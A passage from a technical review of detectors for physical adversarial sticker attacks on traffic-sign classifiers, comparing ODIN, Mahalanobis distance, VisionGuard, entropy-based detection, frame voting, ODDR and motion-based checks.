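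A sticker could also be designed to trigger ODIN. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) distinguishes attacks that make a detector accept an unfamiliar image from attacks that make it reject a familiar one. Against a softmax score, the first kind moves the output away from equal probabilities for all classes, and the second kind moves it towards them. If a car discarded every sign that ODIN flagged, a sticker that only lowered the network's confidence could make the car ignore a stop sign, so the attack could succeed even though ODIN detected it.

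Printing makes the outcome harder to predict. Biton and colleagues found that printing removed most of their patches' effect, so a sticker designed to cause a high-confidence error may cause a low-confidence one on the road.

### What photographed attacks reveal about confidence

The few published confidence values for photographed attacks vary. The "toaster" sticker of Brown and colleagues caused a confident error, and RP2 stickers mostly did the same on GTSRB-CNN. But on LISA-CNN, the top softmax value under RP2 stickers fell as low as 0.37.

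Ordinary confidence doesn't determine g, so the low LISA-CNN values don't by themselves show that ODIN would catch these attacks. The next table gives three invented sets of logits for a network with 17 classes.

| Sign | Logits | Ordinary confidence | Gap g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.37, the other 16 at 0 | 0.99 | 6.9 |
| Stickered, all rivals equal | 2.24, the other 16 at 0 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| Stickered, two close rivals | 12, 11.85, 11.82, the other 14 at 0 | 0.37 | 9.9 |

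Both stickered signs have a confidence of 0.37. ODIN would rank the sign whose rival classes all have equal scores as less familiar than the clean sign, and the sign with two close rival classes as more familiar. The second case could realistically occur with road signs, because LISA-CNN has several speed-limit classes, and a sticker that makes a stop sign resemble one of them might also raise the scores of the others.

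*APRICOT* has more photographs but used object detectors. Each photograph shows one of 60 patches, which typically fills about 2% of the picture. Among predictions with a confidence above 0.30, confidence followed similar distributions whether or not a patch had caused the prediction, so a threshold on plain confidence would have separated the two groups poorly. This is the broadest physical evidence against relying on confidence, but it doesn't measure ODIN's score. It also compares predictions in pictures that all contained a patch, whereas ODIN would have to separate attacked signs from clean ones.

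### The measurement that would decide

Settling the question requires the full set of logits for photographed attacks and for clean photographs of the same objects. The AdvNet dataset of Kantaros and colleagues already contains both kinds of photograph. A researcher could run them through LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, save all the logits for each image (17 for LISA-CNN, 43 for GTSRB-CNN), and compare g between clean and stickered signs of the same type. If g is mostly larger for the stickered signs, ODIN's AUROC before the input step will be below 50%. If g is mostly smaller, the AUROC will be above 50%, and its exact value would show whether ODIN is useful.

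The comparison should separate stickers that fooled the network from those that didn't. LISA-CNN still classified about a third of AdvNet's stickered stop signs correctly. Those signs might have small gaps because the sticker lowered the network's confidence in the correct class, while the successful attacks might have large ones. The pooled AUROC could then be fairly high even though ODIN mainly flagged signs that the network still classified correctly.

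ODIN's input step could also change the ranking. At a high temperature, the gap after a step of size ε is approximately

g(x) + ε · Σ |∂g/∂xⱼ|, summing over the pixel values xⱼ

A stickered sign with a large gap could therefore get a low score if g responds only weakly to small pixel changes. Liang and colleagues found that this response is weaker for unfamiliar images, but nobody seems to have checked whether the same is true of photographed attacks. Checking would require the logits from before and after the perturbation step, with ε chosen without the stickered test images.

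The videos of Kaur and colleagues could provide a second test. Their method works with any single-image detector in place of VG, so ODIN could be used instead, with its threshold chosen on AdvNet and kept the same for the videos.

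## Why would a detector validated on digital attacks lose accuracy on stickers?

Nobody seems to have tested the same Mahalanobis detector and network on both digital attacks and photographed stickers, so the loss of accuracy is still partly an assumption. Lorenz and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison, using only digitally altered image files. When they confined the PGD attack to a small square, MD's AUROC fell by 10, 15 and 34 points on their three networks. A concentrated change can therefore be harder for MD to detect even without a printer or camera. But on two of those networks, MD was also close to chance on FGSM, which changes the whole image, so concentration isn't the only factor.

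MD might do worse on stickers for four plausible reasons. More than one could apply to the same detector, and each would need a different fix.

### Features that don't fit the Gaussian assumption

Kaur and colleagues suggest that MD did poorly on yield signs because it assumes that features are Gaussian at every layer of the network. They write that earlier work validated this assumption for digital attacks and unfamiliar images but that it may not hold for some physical attacks. They call this "a potential reason" and do not test it.

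The Gaussian assumption is about the clean training images, so a sticker can't make it less accurate. However, the shared covariance V can poorly describe how the clean images of some class vary, which makes Mahalanobis distance a poor guide to what is unusual for that class.

Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature, with a variance of 0.5 in the first class and 1.5 in the second. The pooled variance is 1, and a threshold of 3.84 on the squared distance would flag 5% of clean images if both classes had that variance. Instead, it flags 0.6% of the first class and 11% of the second. An attack can also move images in the first class farther without being flagged, up to 2.8 of the class's own standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1.6 for the second. Unequal spread could therefore explain why MD flagged so many clean yield signs. But a class with many false alarms should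 also have few missed attacks, and MD missed most of the stickered yield signs.

The best evidence on the assumption itself comes from Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, who looked at the length of the feature vector, ‖f(x)‖. If a class's features are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance V, and there are many of them, nearly all the lengths should be close to

√( tr V + ‖μ‖² )

where tr V is the sum of the variances. In SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, the lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. The variances of individual classes also differed from the shared one. Müller and Hein scored this mismatch at 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for a vision transformer trained with a careful mix of image augmentation and regularisation. MD worked much better on the second network. With thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass, it missed 31.3%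 of the images in a set of new classes, compared with 58.2% for SwinV2-B.

In networks like SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors get small distances whether or not they are familiar. Plain images of a single colour often produce short feature vectors, so MD can accept them as normal. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of simple synthetic images on three networks, and MD missed more than 10% of the images in 5, 10 and 14 of the sets respectively. They then divided each feature vector by its length, f(x)/‖f(x)‖, both before fitting MD and before scoring. With this change, MD did not miss more than 10% of the images in any set on any of the three networks. A flat black or white sticker might also shorten the feature vector and so lower MD's score, but this is speculation.

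Over 44 ImageNet networks, normalisation cut the average share of unfamiliar images that MD missed from 42.5% to 34.9%. It made detection worse on three networks, including a standard ResNet-50, where the share rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. It also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. On SwinV2-B, the familiar images that MD wrongly rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 afterwards. A perfect fit should produce false alarms in all 1,000, so some classes still get more than their share, as yield signs did with LISA-CNN.

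All of this evidence comes from natural photographs and synthetic noise, with no attacks. Müller and Hein examined only the features just before the logits, mostly in large networks, and they suspect that MD's problems are less severe on smaller tasks. LISA-CNN has 17 classes and three convolutional layers, so its features may fit the assumption better or worse than SwinV2-B's.

A bad Gaussian fit to clean images should hurt the detection of digital attacks as well. It could explain why MD does worse on one sign or network than on another, but it would explain a gap between digital attacks and stickers only if stickers tend to move features in directions where the fit is especially bad. In addition, kernel density estimation, which makes no Gaussian assumption, did about as well as MD on AdvNet.

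A researcher could check the fit using only clean photographs. If a class is Gaussian with covariance V, the squared Mahalanobis distances of its images from the class mean follow a chi-squared distribution, whose mean equals the number of features. Comparing the measured distances with this distribution at each layer would show whether yield signs fit worse than stop signs. The researcher could then refit MD with normalised features, or with a separate covariance for each class, and rescore stickers and digital attacks on the same network. If the refitted detector improved much more on stickers than on digital attacks, the Gaussian assumption would explain the gap.

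### Settings fitted to another kind of attack

MD adds up weighted distances from several layers, and its inventors chose the weights using examples of abnormal images. If those examples all contain faint noise over the whole picture, the layers where that noise is easiest to detect will get more weight. A sticker may be most visible at other layers.

MD also averages each filter's responses over the whole image, which dilutes a local change. If noise raises a filter's response by 1 everywhere, the average also rises by 1. A sticker that covers 10% of the image and raises the response by 5 only there increases the average by just 0.5. This dilution is probably worst in early layers, because their filters respond to small regions, while later layers combine information from larger parts of the image. Weights that favour early layers could therefore work well on digital noise but badly on stickers.

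The choice of layers can matter a great deal. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee and colleagues compared MD on a single layer with MD on several, using unaltered familiar and unfamiliar images. Using several layers raised the AUROC from 35.6% to 88.4% on a small vision transformer, but only from 41.1% to 45.5% on Swin-T, another transformer.

Which layers work best also depends on how the image has been altered. With the researchers' detector, random noise made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to separate in the later layers, while defocus blur did so in the early ones. Single-layer versions sometimes beat the full detector on one type of corruption but failed badly on others. These were corruptions rather than attacks, and the detector wasn't MD, so the results support the general idea but don't show which layers a sticker affects.

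In the original tests of MD, weights fitted on FGSM mostly worked well on other digital attacks. A sticker differs from FGSM more than any of those attacks did, so MD could lose more accuracy on stickers, but nobody has measured this.

This explanation is weaker than it first appears for the road-sign experiment. Kaur and colleagues set MD's threshold on AdvNet's stickered signs rather than on digital attacks, and MD's AUROC there, which was modest, doesn't depend on a threshold.

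The remaining possible explanation is the layer weights, but Kaur and colleagues don't specify which images they used to fit them. If those images included stickered signs, MD's weights were already fitted to the right kind of example, and this explanation fails for their result. If the images were digital attacks, it is still possible. A mismatch in the weights matters more for anyone who installs a detector with settings from a digital benchmark, since they would have no stickered images to correct either the weights or the threshold.

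To test whether the layer weights cause the loss of accuracy, a researcher could compute MD's AUROC on stickers for each layer separately. If one layer separates stickered from clean signs well but the weighted sum doesn't, the weights are the cause. If every layer does badly, reweighting probably won't help much. The researcher should then compare three sets of weights on the same network, one fitted to digital attacks, one fitted to stickers on a different type of sign, and one with all weights equal, and test each on stickers that weren't used for fitting.

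### The camera changes clean images too

In a car, clean images vary with the light, the distance and the camera settings, which they did not in the detectors' original tests. This variation can raise the scores of clean signs, making a detector less useful even if stickers raise its score as much as ever.

A new threshold solves the problem if every score has risen by the same amount. But if the new conditions make the scores more variable, the AUROC itself falls. Suppose clean and attacked scores are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 and 2. The AUROC is then 92%. If changes in light and camera add independent variation with a standard deviation of 1.5 to each score, the AUROC falls to 78%, even though the sticker still raises the score by 2 points on average.

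Baek and colleagues tested how photographing a picture affects a network's ability to classify it. They showed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the lamps on and off and at different sensor sensitivities, shutter speeds and apertures. ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original test pictures correctly but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure. It reached 80.1% at the best manual settings, so much of the loss came from automatic exposure settings, which suit people better than networks. The largest network tested, with 1.1 billion parameters, lost only about ten percentage points under automatic exposure.

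The warning scores also changed. Three detectors, including ODIN, clearly separated the original pictures from unfamiliar textures on an EfficientNet classifier, but their scores for the photographs covered the whole range between the two groups. The test didn't include MD, but it did include ViM, which also uses feature statistics from the training data. ViM scored many photographs as familiar at settings where the classifier got nearly everything wrong. A bad exposure can therefore lower a warning score as well as raise it, possibly because very dark or washed-out pictures contain little variation and produce weak features.

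In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested whether nine detectors, including MD, notice new classes or just a new style of picture. They collected 31,807 images from 637 new classes that otherwise look much like ordinary ImageNet photographs, and checked them by hand. Each detector had to separate these from images of known classes, some in an unusual style. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 networks, with new classes as the images to flag.

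| Images of known classes | MD | Largest softmax value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.8% | 79.8% |
| Corrupted photographs | 43.6% | 55.5% |
| Artistic renditions | 37.8% | 48.0% |
| Sketches | 30.7% | 46.4% |

In the last row, MD gave a sketch of a known object a higher warning score than a photograph of a new object in about 69% of pairs. Plain softmax also did worse than chance there, but by a smaller margin. When the task was to flag misclassified images as well as new classes, MD's AUROC in the lower three rows was between 51.0% and 58.4%, compared with 76.1% to 80.8% for softmax. This resembles the yield-sign videos, where MD raised many false alarms on clean signs that LISA-CNN classified correctly.

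Even a small change in framing can shift a detector's score substantially. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network's confidence in the right answer fell only from about 100% to 98%. ViM scored the original picture as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6%. This is a single example and doesn't include MD, but a car driving towards a sign produces this kind of change continuously.

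In corruption tests by Lee and colleagues in 2026, the AUROC of multi-layer MD fell from 86.9% to 36.4% on ImageNet, while ODIN's fell only from 81.9% to 80.0%. The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-100, where MD fell from 86.4% to 61.0% and ODIN from 69.5% to 64.5%. Normalising the features reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. On ImageNet, single-layer MD fell from 80.6% to 26.3% without normalisation and from 90.5% to 62.0% with it. A poor fit to the Gaussian assumption may therefore make MD more sensitive to changes in appearance.

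Of the explanations so far, this one has the best support, at least for the false alarms, which roughly tripled between AdvNet's photographs and the videos. But sketches and the heaviest corruptions are far more extreme than the difference between two sets of daylight phone pictures. The camera also can't fully explain the false alarms, because MD flagged only 2.6% of the clean stop-sign frames with LISA-CNN. If new recording conditions alone raised the scores, MD should have flagged more of those frames, unless conditions differed between videos or LISA-CNN's features for stop signs are more stable.

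To find out whether the loss comes from the stickers or from printing and photographing, a researcher could print clean, digitally attacked and stickered versions of a picture of a sign, photograph all three under the same range of conditions, and score both the files and the photographs. The comparison should use only digital attacks that still fool the classifier once printed, since some would not. If MD loses as much accuracy on these attacks as on the stickers, the cause is the printing and photographing. If it loses much more on the stickers, something about the stickers themselves must be responsible.

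### Stickers that move features in ordinary directions

A sticker could also change the features a lot without changing MD's score much. As the two-dimensional example of Mahalanobis distance showed, even large movements have little effect on the score in directions where clean images already vary, and the score is based on the distance to the nearest class, even if that class is wrong.

Stickers may be harder for MD to detect than faint digital attacks. A faint digital attack can rely on exact pixel values, which may produce combinations of features that no real sign produces. A sticker has to work at many distances and angles, which rules out most such patterns. The patterns that still work may resemble real variation, such as dirt, shadow or an object covering part of a sign. If the training images contain these things, V already includes that variation, so MD divides the sticker's effect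 by a large variance.

The second possibility is that the sticker moves the features close to the mean of the attacker's target class. Let D² be the squared Mahalanobis distance between two class means, and suppose an attack moves an image from the first mean a fraction t of the way to the second. With no other class nearby, its squared distance to the nearest mean is

d² = D² · min( t², (1 − t)² )

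With D² = 36, this is 9 at the halfway point and 1.44 at both t = 0.2 and t = 0.8. For two equally common Gaussian classes, the classifier changes its answer at the halfway point, so an attack that only just succeeds would look the most suspicious, and pushing it further would make it look more normal.

Digital attacks show the opposite pattern. DeepFool, which only just fools the classifier, was often the hardest attack to detect in MD's original tests. PGD pushes much further, yet MD detected it almost perfectly in the ImageNet test of Lorenz and colleagues. An attack can evidently fool the classifier without getting close to the mean of the target class, because the region that a network assigns to a class extends far beyond that class's training images. The proposed explanation for stickers would therefore work only if they moved features along a more natural path than digital attacks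 do.

The yield-sign videos give this idea some support. The stickers usually changed LISA-CNN's prediction without raising MD's alarm rate, as one would expect if they had moved the features in an ordinary direction or towards another class.

The other signs fit this explanation less well. On AdvNet, stickers made LISA-CNN classify yield signs and Speed Limit 35 signs as the attacker's target class about equally often, but in the videos MD detected far more of the stickered speed limit frames than the stickered yield frames. So reaching the target class doesn't seem to be enough to avoid detection, although the success rates and detection rates come from different recordings.

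Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe a pattern that would help test this. They measured each image's distance to every class mean, whereas MD uses only the smallest distance. Familiar images were close to one mean and far from the others, so their distances had a high variance across classes. Unfamiliar images were farther from even their nearest mean, and their distances had a lower variance. Kim and Yoon link this to neural collapse, a tendency of well-trained networks to pack each class tightly around its mean and space the means evenly. They studied only natural images, and a small network with 91% accuracy, such as LISA-CNN, may show the pattern less clearly.

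The same list of distances for a stickered stop sign would show where the sticker moved its features. If they are still near the "stop" mean, they have stayed within the normal range for that class. If they are near the target class's mean and far from the rest, they have moved into the wrong class, and adding the variance to the score, as Kim and Yoon do, wouldn't help, because the distances would have the same pattern as those of a familiar image. If they are far from every mean, MD should already give the sign a high score.

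One more measurement would test the first possibility directly. Let Δ be the average shift in features between clean and stickered views of a sign, matched as closely as possible for distance and light, and compute

r = (Δᵀ V⁻¹ Δ) / ‖Δ‖²

The ratio r is the squared Mahalanobis distance per unit of squared movement. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it was 0.25 for the feature with a variance of 4 and 4 for the feature with a variance of 0.25. The first possibility, that stickers move features in directions where MD increases slowly, is right if r is much lower for stickers than for digital attacks on the same signs, and wrong if r is about the same. None of the studies discussed here reports r for a photographed sticker.

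### An attacker who knows the detector

Attackers who take the detector into account have defeated feature-distance detection in digital tests, as Borji showed for MD in July 2026. The RP2 stickers on signs, by contrast, were designed only to fool the classifier, so MD missed them without anyone trying to evade it. Normalised features, better layer weights or a threshold set for the right camera might reduce such accidental misses, but an attacker who knows about these changes could optimise against them too.

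An attack that evades Mahalanobis distance (MD) detection in a digital image might still fail on a real sign. A printed sticker would have to keep the classifier wrong and the MD small from every position along the road and in any lighting.

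## Which detectors do better on physical attacks, and does combining video frames help?

On single frames of the filmed road signs, VisionGuard (VG) did best with LISA-CNN and the entropy-based detector (ED) did best with GTSRB-CNN. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector (MD), both check whether changing the image also changes the classifier's output. They don't model what clean signs look like, so a poor Gaussian fit can't affect them, but they need an image change that alters the output more for stickered signs than for clean ones.

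### How VisionGuard scores an image

VG, as Kantaros and colleagues designed it, first runs the classifier on the image x to get its softmax values g(x). It then applies a transformation t that shouldn't alter what the picture shows, such as JPEG compression, rotation or brightening, and runs the classifier on the transformed image to get g(t(x)). VG raises an alarm if the difference between the two outputs reaches a threshold τ.

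The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Writing g for the first output and g′ for the second, it is

D(g, g′) = Σ g_c log(g_c / g′_c), summing over the classes c

D(g, g′) is zero when the outputs are identical, and large when g′ gives little probability to a class that has high probability under g. D(g, g′) and D(g′, g) usually differ, so VG calculates both and uses the smaller. Kaur and colleagues kept this original rule, though they mention that other researchers found the larger value works better.

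Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for a clean sign, and 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 after brightening. The two divergences are 0.037 and 0.044, and the score is the smaller one, 0.037. Now suppose a sign with stickers starts with the same output, but brightening changes it to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The divergences are then 1.84 and 2.19, so the score is 1.84. The threshold for LISA-CNN was 0.43, so VG would flag only the second sign. VG can also flag a sign when the predicted class stays the same but its probability drops sharply, whereas ED flags a sign only when the class changes.

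Kantaros and colleagues choose the threshold whose true and false positive rates come closest to perfect detection. The LISA-CNN threshold of 0.43, chosen on AdvNet, also worked on the small drive-by set, flagging every attacked frame and no clean one. But thresholds differ greatly between networks. The threshold was 0.78 for GTSRB-CNN and 3.6 for one brightness setting in the pasted-patch test on ResNet-50. VG needs no training images, but someone still has to set its threshold for each network.

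### Digital noise and stickers call for different transformations

Kantaros and colleagues used JPEG compression at quality 92 for digital attacks and strong brightening for stickers. The table gives VG's AUROC with each.

| Images | Attack | JPEG 92 | Brightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | digital, 10 settings | 85.6–99.8% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | digital, 13 settings | 76.9–94.2% | not reported |
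| MNIST | digital, 13 settings | 57.1–96.3% | not reported |
| AdvNet, LISA-CNN | photographed stickers | 66.37% | 89.43% |
| AdvNet, GTSRB-CNN | photographed stickers | 86.21% | 97.81% |
| Drive-by frames, LISA-CNN | photographed stickers and posters | 77.35% | 100% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, where faint digital noise lies. A sticker mostly survives because it is a large, high-contrast shape. Brightening makes the black stickers less visible, and AUROC rose on both networks with each stronger brightness setting.

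This is the closest the literature on these signs comes to testing one detector on both digital and physical attacks, and it shows a large drop on LISA-CNN, where VG with JPEG did worse on stickered signs than on any digital attack on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The result for GTSRB-CNN is less clear, because 86.21% is in the middle of the CIFAR-10 range. The digital and physical tests also used different networks, so it is safer to compare JPEG with brightening on the same photographs, where brightening did better by 12 to 23 points.

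Some transformations did much worse than either. Shrinking the sign slightly and filling the edge with black gave AUROCs between 51% and 68% on LISA-CNN. Shrinking it to 3 by 3 pixels gave 27.13% on LISA-CNN and 3.36% on GTSRB-CNN, so the output changed more for clean signs than for stickered ones. At that size, a clean sign is unrecognisable, so the classifier's output shifts away from a correct answer that probably had high confidence.

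Choosing brightening based on AdvNet results may have slightly raised its AUROC on AdvNet. But the exact brightness level matters little, since the two strongest settings differ by less than half a point on both networks. Brightening also worked on the drive-by frames.

Choosing a transformation for each kind of attack is a bigger problem. The paper assumes the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, but a defender who doesn't know whether it will be digital or physical can't choose between JPEG and brightening. A system could run both and raise an alarm if either score is high. That would take three runs of the classifier per image instead of two, and would add false alarms. If each test independently flagged 10% of clean images, the two together would flag 19%. A sticker whose colours survive strong brightening might also need another transformation.

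### An attacker who knows about VisionGuard

Kantaros and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. They argue that attacks designed to evade both are too slow for real-time systems, since even an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack took them more than 16 seconds per ImageNet image. This argument is reasonable for attacks that alter a car's camera feed while the car is moving, but it doesn't apply to stickers, which an attacker can spend days designing before any car arrives.

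*VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), the first paper on the method, covered only digital attacks and was more open about this weakness. It says an attacker may bypass the detector by adding its divergence score to the attack's objective, and suggests picking the transformation at random for each image so that the attacker can't know which score to target. In a preliminary test, AUROC fell by only 2% to 5% when the attacker's estimate of the score was far from the true one. The paper also reports that the attack distorted the images considerably, but this wouldn't deter someone making a visible sticker.

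An attacker could counter random transformations by designing a sticker that keeps the output stable on average across them. RP2 already averages over many views of a sign, including synthetic changes in brightness. Its stickers still failed under VG's strong brightening, perhaps because the synthetic changes were milder. Neither paper on VG tests a sticker optimised to withstand brightening.

### The majority vote and its bound

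A car's camera captures the same sign in many frames as the car approaches, so a detector doesn't have to decide from one picture. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) say in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* that designers of sign recognition systems still often ignore this.

Kaur and colleagues built majority-vote versions of all three detectors. In each version, the single-frame detector labels each recent frame clean or attacked, and the system flags the sign if at least half of the frames are labelled attacked.

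They also prove a condition under which the vote is more accurate than a single frame. Let p be the probability that the detector is right about one frame, and L the number of past frames. If p is above 0.5 and the errors in different frames are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

probability that the vote is wrong ≤ 2 exp( −L(2p − 1)² / 2 )

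A single frame is wrong with probability 1 − p. Requiring the right-hand side to be smaller than this and solving for L gives the paper's bound:

L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

For p = 0.6, the numerator is 2 × (0.693 + 0.916) = 3.22 and the denominator is 0.04, so L must exceed 80. For p = 0.9, L must exceed about 9.4. The caption of the paper's graph gives 40.24 and 4.69, half the correct values, apparently because the calculation omitted the leading factor of 2.

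Even the correct values are far more frames than necessary. The bound guarantees that voting improves accuracy above a certain number of frames, but voting can also help with fewer. If errors are independent, a majority vote over three frames already raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%, or from 90% to 97.2%. With 81 frames, it would raise accuracy from 60% to about 97%.

Majority voting across frames makes a detector less accurate if it is usually wrong on single frames. MD was right on 34% of the stickered yield-sign frames. If its errors were independent, a vote over three frames would be right only 27% of the time, and a vote over about 30 frames only 3% of the time.

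### Why neighbouring frames are not independent

In the actual videos, combining frames barely changed MD's accuracy on stickered yield signs. It was 34% on single frames, 33.3% with a vote over a 30-frame window, and 33.3% with a vote over all frames so far. If errors had been independent across frames, voting would have lowered accuracy to 3%.

Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same picture, so a detector that misses the sticker in one will usually miss it in the next. A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If every pair of frames has the same correlation ρ in its errors, averaging L frames is only as informative as averaging

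L / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1 and the 360 frames of a 12-second video, this is 9.8, and no video of any length would be worth more than 10.

How much voting helps therefore depends on how a detector's errors are spread across the videos, as well as on its average accuracy. If a detector is right on 60% of the frames in every video, a long enough vote corrects all its errors. If it is instead right on every frame in 60% of the videos and wrong on every frame in the rest, voting corrects nothing. MD's results on yield signs resemble the second case. On clean yield signs, its single-frame accuracy was 61.8%, which satisfies p > 0.5, but its accuracy with voting was only 54.6% over a 30-frame window and 60% over all frames.

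Kaur and colleagues say that the yield-sign results don't contradict their theorem, because figures from so few frames may be inaccurate. A simpler reason is that the theorem doesn't apply to either the stickered or the clean yield signs, because p is below 0.5 on the stickered ones and the frames of the clean ones are not independent.

### What voting did on the sign videos

The table shows each detector's accuracy on single frames, followed by its accuracy when voting over all frames up to the current one.

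| Network and sign | MD | ED | VG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, clean stop | 97.4 → 99.8% | 86.8 → 93.8% | 87.4 → 93% |
| LISA-CNN, stickered stop | 83.7 → 98.3% | 92.7 → 100% | 97.3 → 99.8% |
| LISA-CNN, clean Speed Limit 35 | 72 → 99.2% | 48.2 → 40.4% | 85.4 → 98.6% |
| LISA-CNN, stickered Speed Limit 35 | 82.2 → 99.2% | 34 → 11.2% | 95.8 → 97.8% |
| LISA-CNN, clean yield | 61.8 → 60% | 95.8 → 99.6% | 92.6 → 100% |
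| LISA-CNN, stickered yield | 34 → 33.3% | 68.5 → 77.2% | 86.3 → 83.3% |
| GTSRB-CNN, clean stop | 73.8 → 83.6% | 91.2 → 99.6% | 85.8 → 93% |
| GTSRB-CNN, stickered stop | 48.5 → 50% | 86 → 98.3% | 77.2 → 97.2% |

Voting raised accuracy in 19 of the 24 comparisons. MD gained most on speed limit signs, where its balanced accuracy rose from 77% to 99%. With voting, MD matched VG on stop and speed limit signs for LISA-CNN but remained weak on yield signs. Averaged over the three signs, balanced accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for MD and from 91% to 95% for VG, while ED's stayed at about 70%.

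Voting made ED less accurate on both clean and stickered speed limit frames. Before voting, it was right on fewer than half of each. On GTSRB-CNN's stop signs, it started well above half, and voting raised its balanced accuracy to 99%, compared with 95% for VG and 67% for MD.

A longer window isn't always better. VG's accuracy on stickered yield signs rose to 90.2% with a 30-frame window but fell to 83.3% with all frames, probably because early mistakes kept outvoting later correct labels. Kaur and colleagues suggest giving more weight to frames taken closer to the sign, but they don't test this.

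Majority voting suits MD badly. MD's threshold was supposed to flag 50% of stickered images and 8% of clean ones, so a stickered sign would often fall short of a majority. If frames were independent, raising the alarm when a quarter of them are flagged would separate stickered signs from clean ones almost perfectly. On GTSRB-CNN's stop signs, MD flagged 48.5% of stickered frames and 26.2% of clean ones, so a cut-off between those rates might have helped, unless MD was right throughout some videos and wrong throughout others. On LISA-CNN's yield signs, MD flagged clean frames more often than stickered ones, so no cut-off between the two rates would help.

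The videos also allow more time for the vote than a car would have. They cover 15 metres in 12 seconds, which is walking pace. A car at 50 km/h covers the same distance in 1.1 seconds, or about 32 frames. The vote would have fewer frames to combine, though each might add more information because the frames would differ more from one another.

Kaur and colleagues assume perfect tracking, so the system always correctly identifies which frames show the same sign. If a sticker made the object detector miss the sign in every frame, there would be no frames to vote on.

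### Running time

Kaur and colleagues timed the detectors on a server processor. VG took 0.018 seconds per sign image, MD 0.023 and ED 0.049. A camera at 30 frames per second delivers an image every 0.033 seconds, so VG and MD could check every frame and ED every second one. The vote takes about 0.00001 seconds. MD also needs 4.4 megabytes to store its means and covariances.

These times are for small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images. VG took 0.08 seconds on an ImageNet image, so it can check about 12 images per second, or every fifth frame from a 55-frame-per-second camera. Kantaros and colleagues say it could check every twelfth frame, but they confuse the number of images checked per second with the interval between checked frames. MD's time would probably grow faster on large networks, because its input step needs a separate gradient calculation for each layer it uses.

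### Finding the patch as an outlier within the image

A detector can also look for the patch itself, by checking whether one part of a picture is unlike the rest. Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023), in *ODDR*, cut each image into overlapping squares of 20 by 20 pixels, which gives about 440 fragments for a standard ImageNet input. They then run an isolation forest, an algorithm that divides the fragments again and again at random values of random pixels. An unusual fragment ends up alone after fewer divisions than an ordinary one. Its score is

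s = 2^(−h / c)

where h is the average number of divisions needed to isolate it and c is the number expected for a typical fragment. A typical fragment scores 0.5, and an extreme outlier scores close to 1.

ODDR marks the 15% to 20% of fragments with the highest scores and looks for regions where many of them overlap. It uses singular value decomposition to rebuild each region from only its strongest patterns, which removes much of the patch's detail but keeps some of the picture. ODDR then passes the repaired image to the classifier.

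Brown and colleagues' patch attack cut a ResNet-152's accuracy on ImageNet from 81.2% to 39.3%, and ODDR restored it to 79.1%. Another patch attack, LAVAN, cut accuracy to 10.1%, and ODDR restored it to 74.1%. ODDR worked about equally well on two transformers and on patches from 38 to 50 pixels wide. Applying it to clean images lowered the ResNet-152's accuracy only slightly, to 79.8%.

These figures are impressive, but unlike the results for MD and VG, they measure how often the classifier is right after the repair. They don't show how many patches ODDR finds or how many clean images it alters. The reported results also use the settings that worked best. The patches were inserted by software, and a printed patch photographed in poor light might stand out less from its surroundings.

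In an appendix, Chattopadhyay and colleagues apply Mahalanobis distance to the same fragments by fitting one distribution to all the fragments of a single image and measuring each fragment's distance from it. The fragments on the patch formed a separate group with much larger distances. Comparing fragments within one image should be less sensitive to a new camera than MD is, because the same exposure affects every fragment. But it may not suit tightly cropped signs, where the letters and border also contrast strongly with the background.

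Evading ODDR appears to weaken the attack. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues forced the average and spread of a patch's pixel values to resemble those of ordinary fragments, the distances no longer formed two groups, so the patch was harder to find. But the patch also lost most of its power, lowering a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 78% to 73%. In Borji's digital tests, by contrast, images could evade MD without losing their effect on the classifier. The ODDR test covers only one evasion strategy, and a better one might weaken the patch less.

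### Checking the car's motion

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to VG, starts from the observation that physical attacks rarely fool a car's vision system in every frame. As the car approaches the attacked object, its vision system may alternate between right and wrong readings, which makes the car drive erratically. VisionGuard doesn't examine the image itself.

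Their system reads the car's satellite positioning and motion sensors and removes noise with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with an estimate from the previous ones. ARIMA, a statistical forecasting model, predicts the car's next motion from its recent motion. The system issues a warning if the actual motion differs from the prediction, and it declares an attack if the differences add up to more than a threshold. This approach covers attacks that hide an object, create a false one, or change a sign's class.

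Han and colleagues tested VisionGuard on nine physical attacks in two driving simulators and in physical scenarios. They report that it detected more attacks and responded faster than two rival defences, one with mathematical guarantees and one that checks visual consistency. Neither rival is an OOD score, so the results don't show how VisionGuard compares with MD. According to the code record for *VisionGuard* (2024), most of the evaluation used a real unmanned ground vehicle, which makes it more realistic than tests on cropped photographs.

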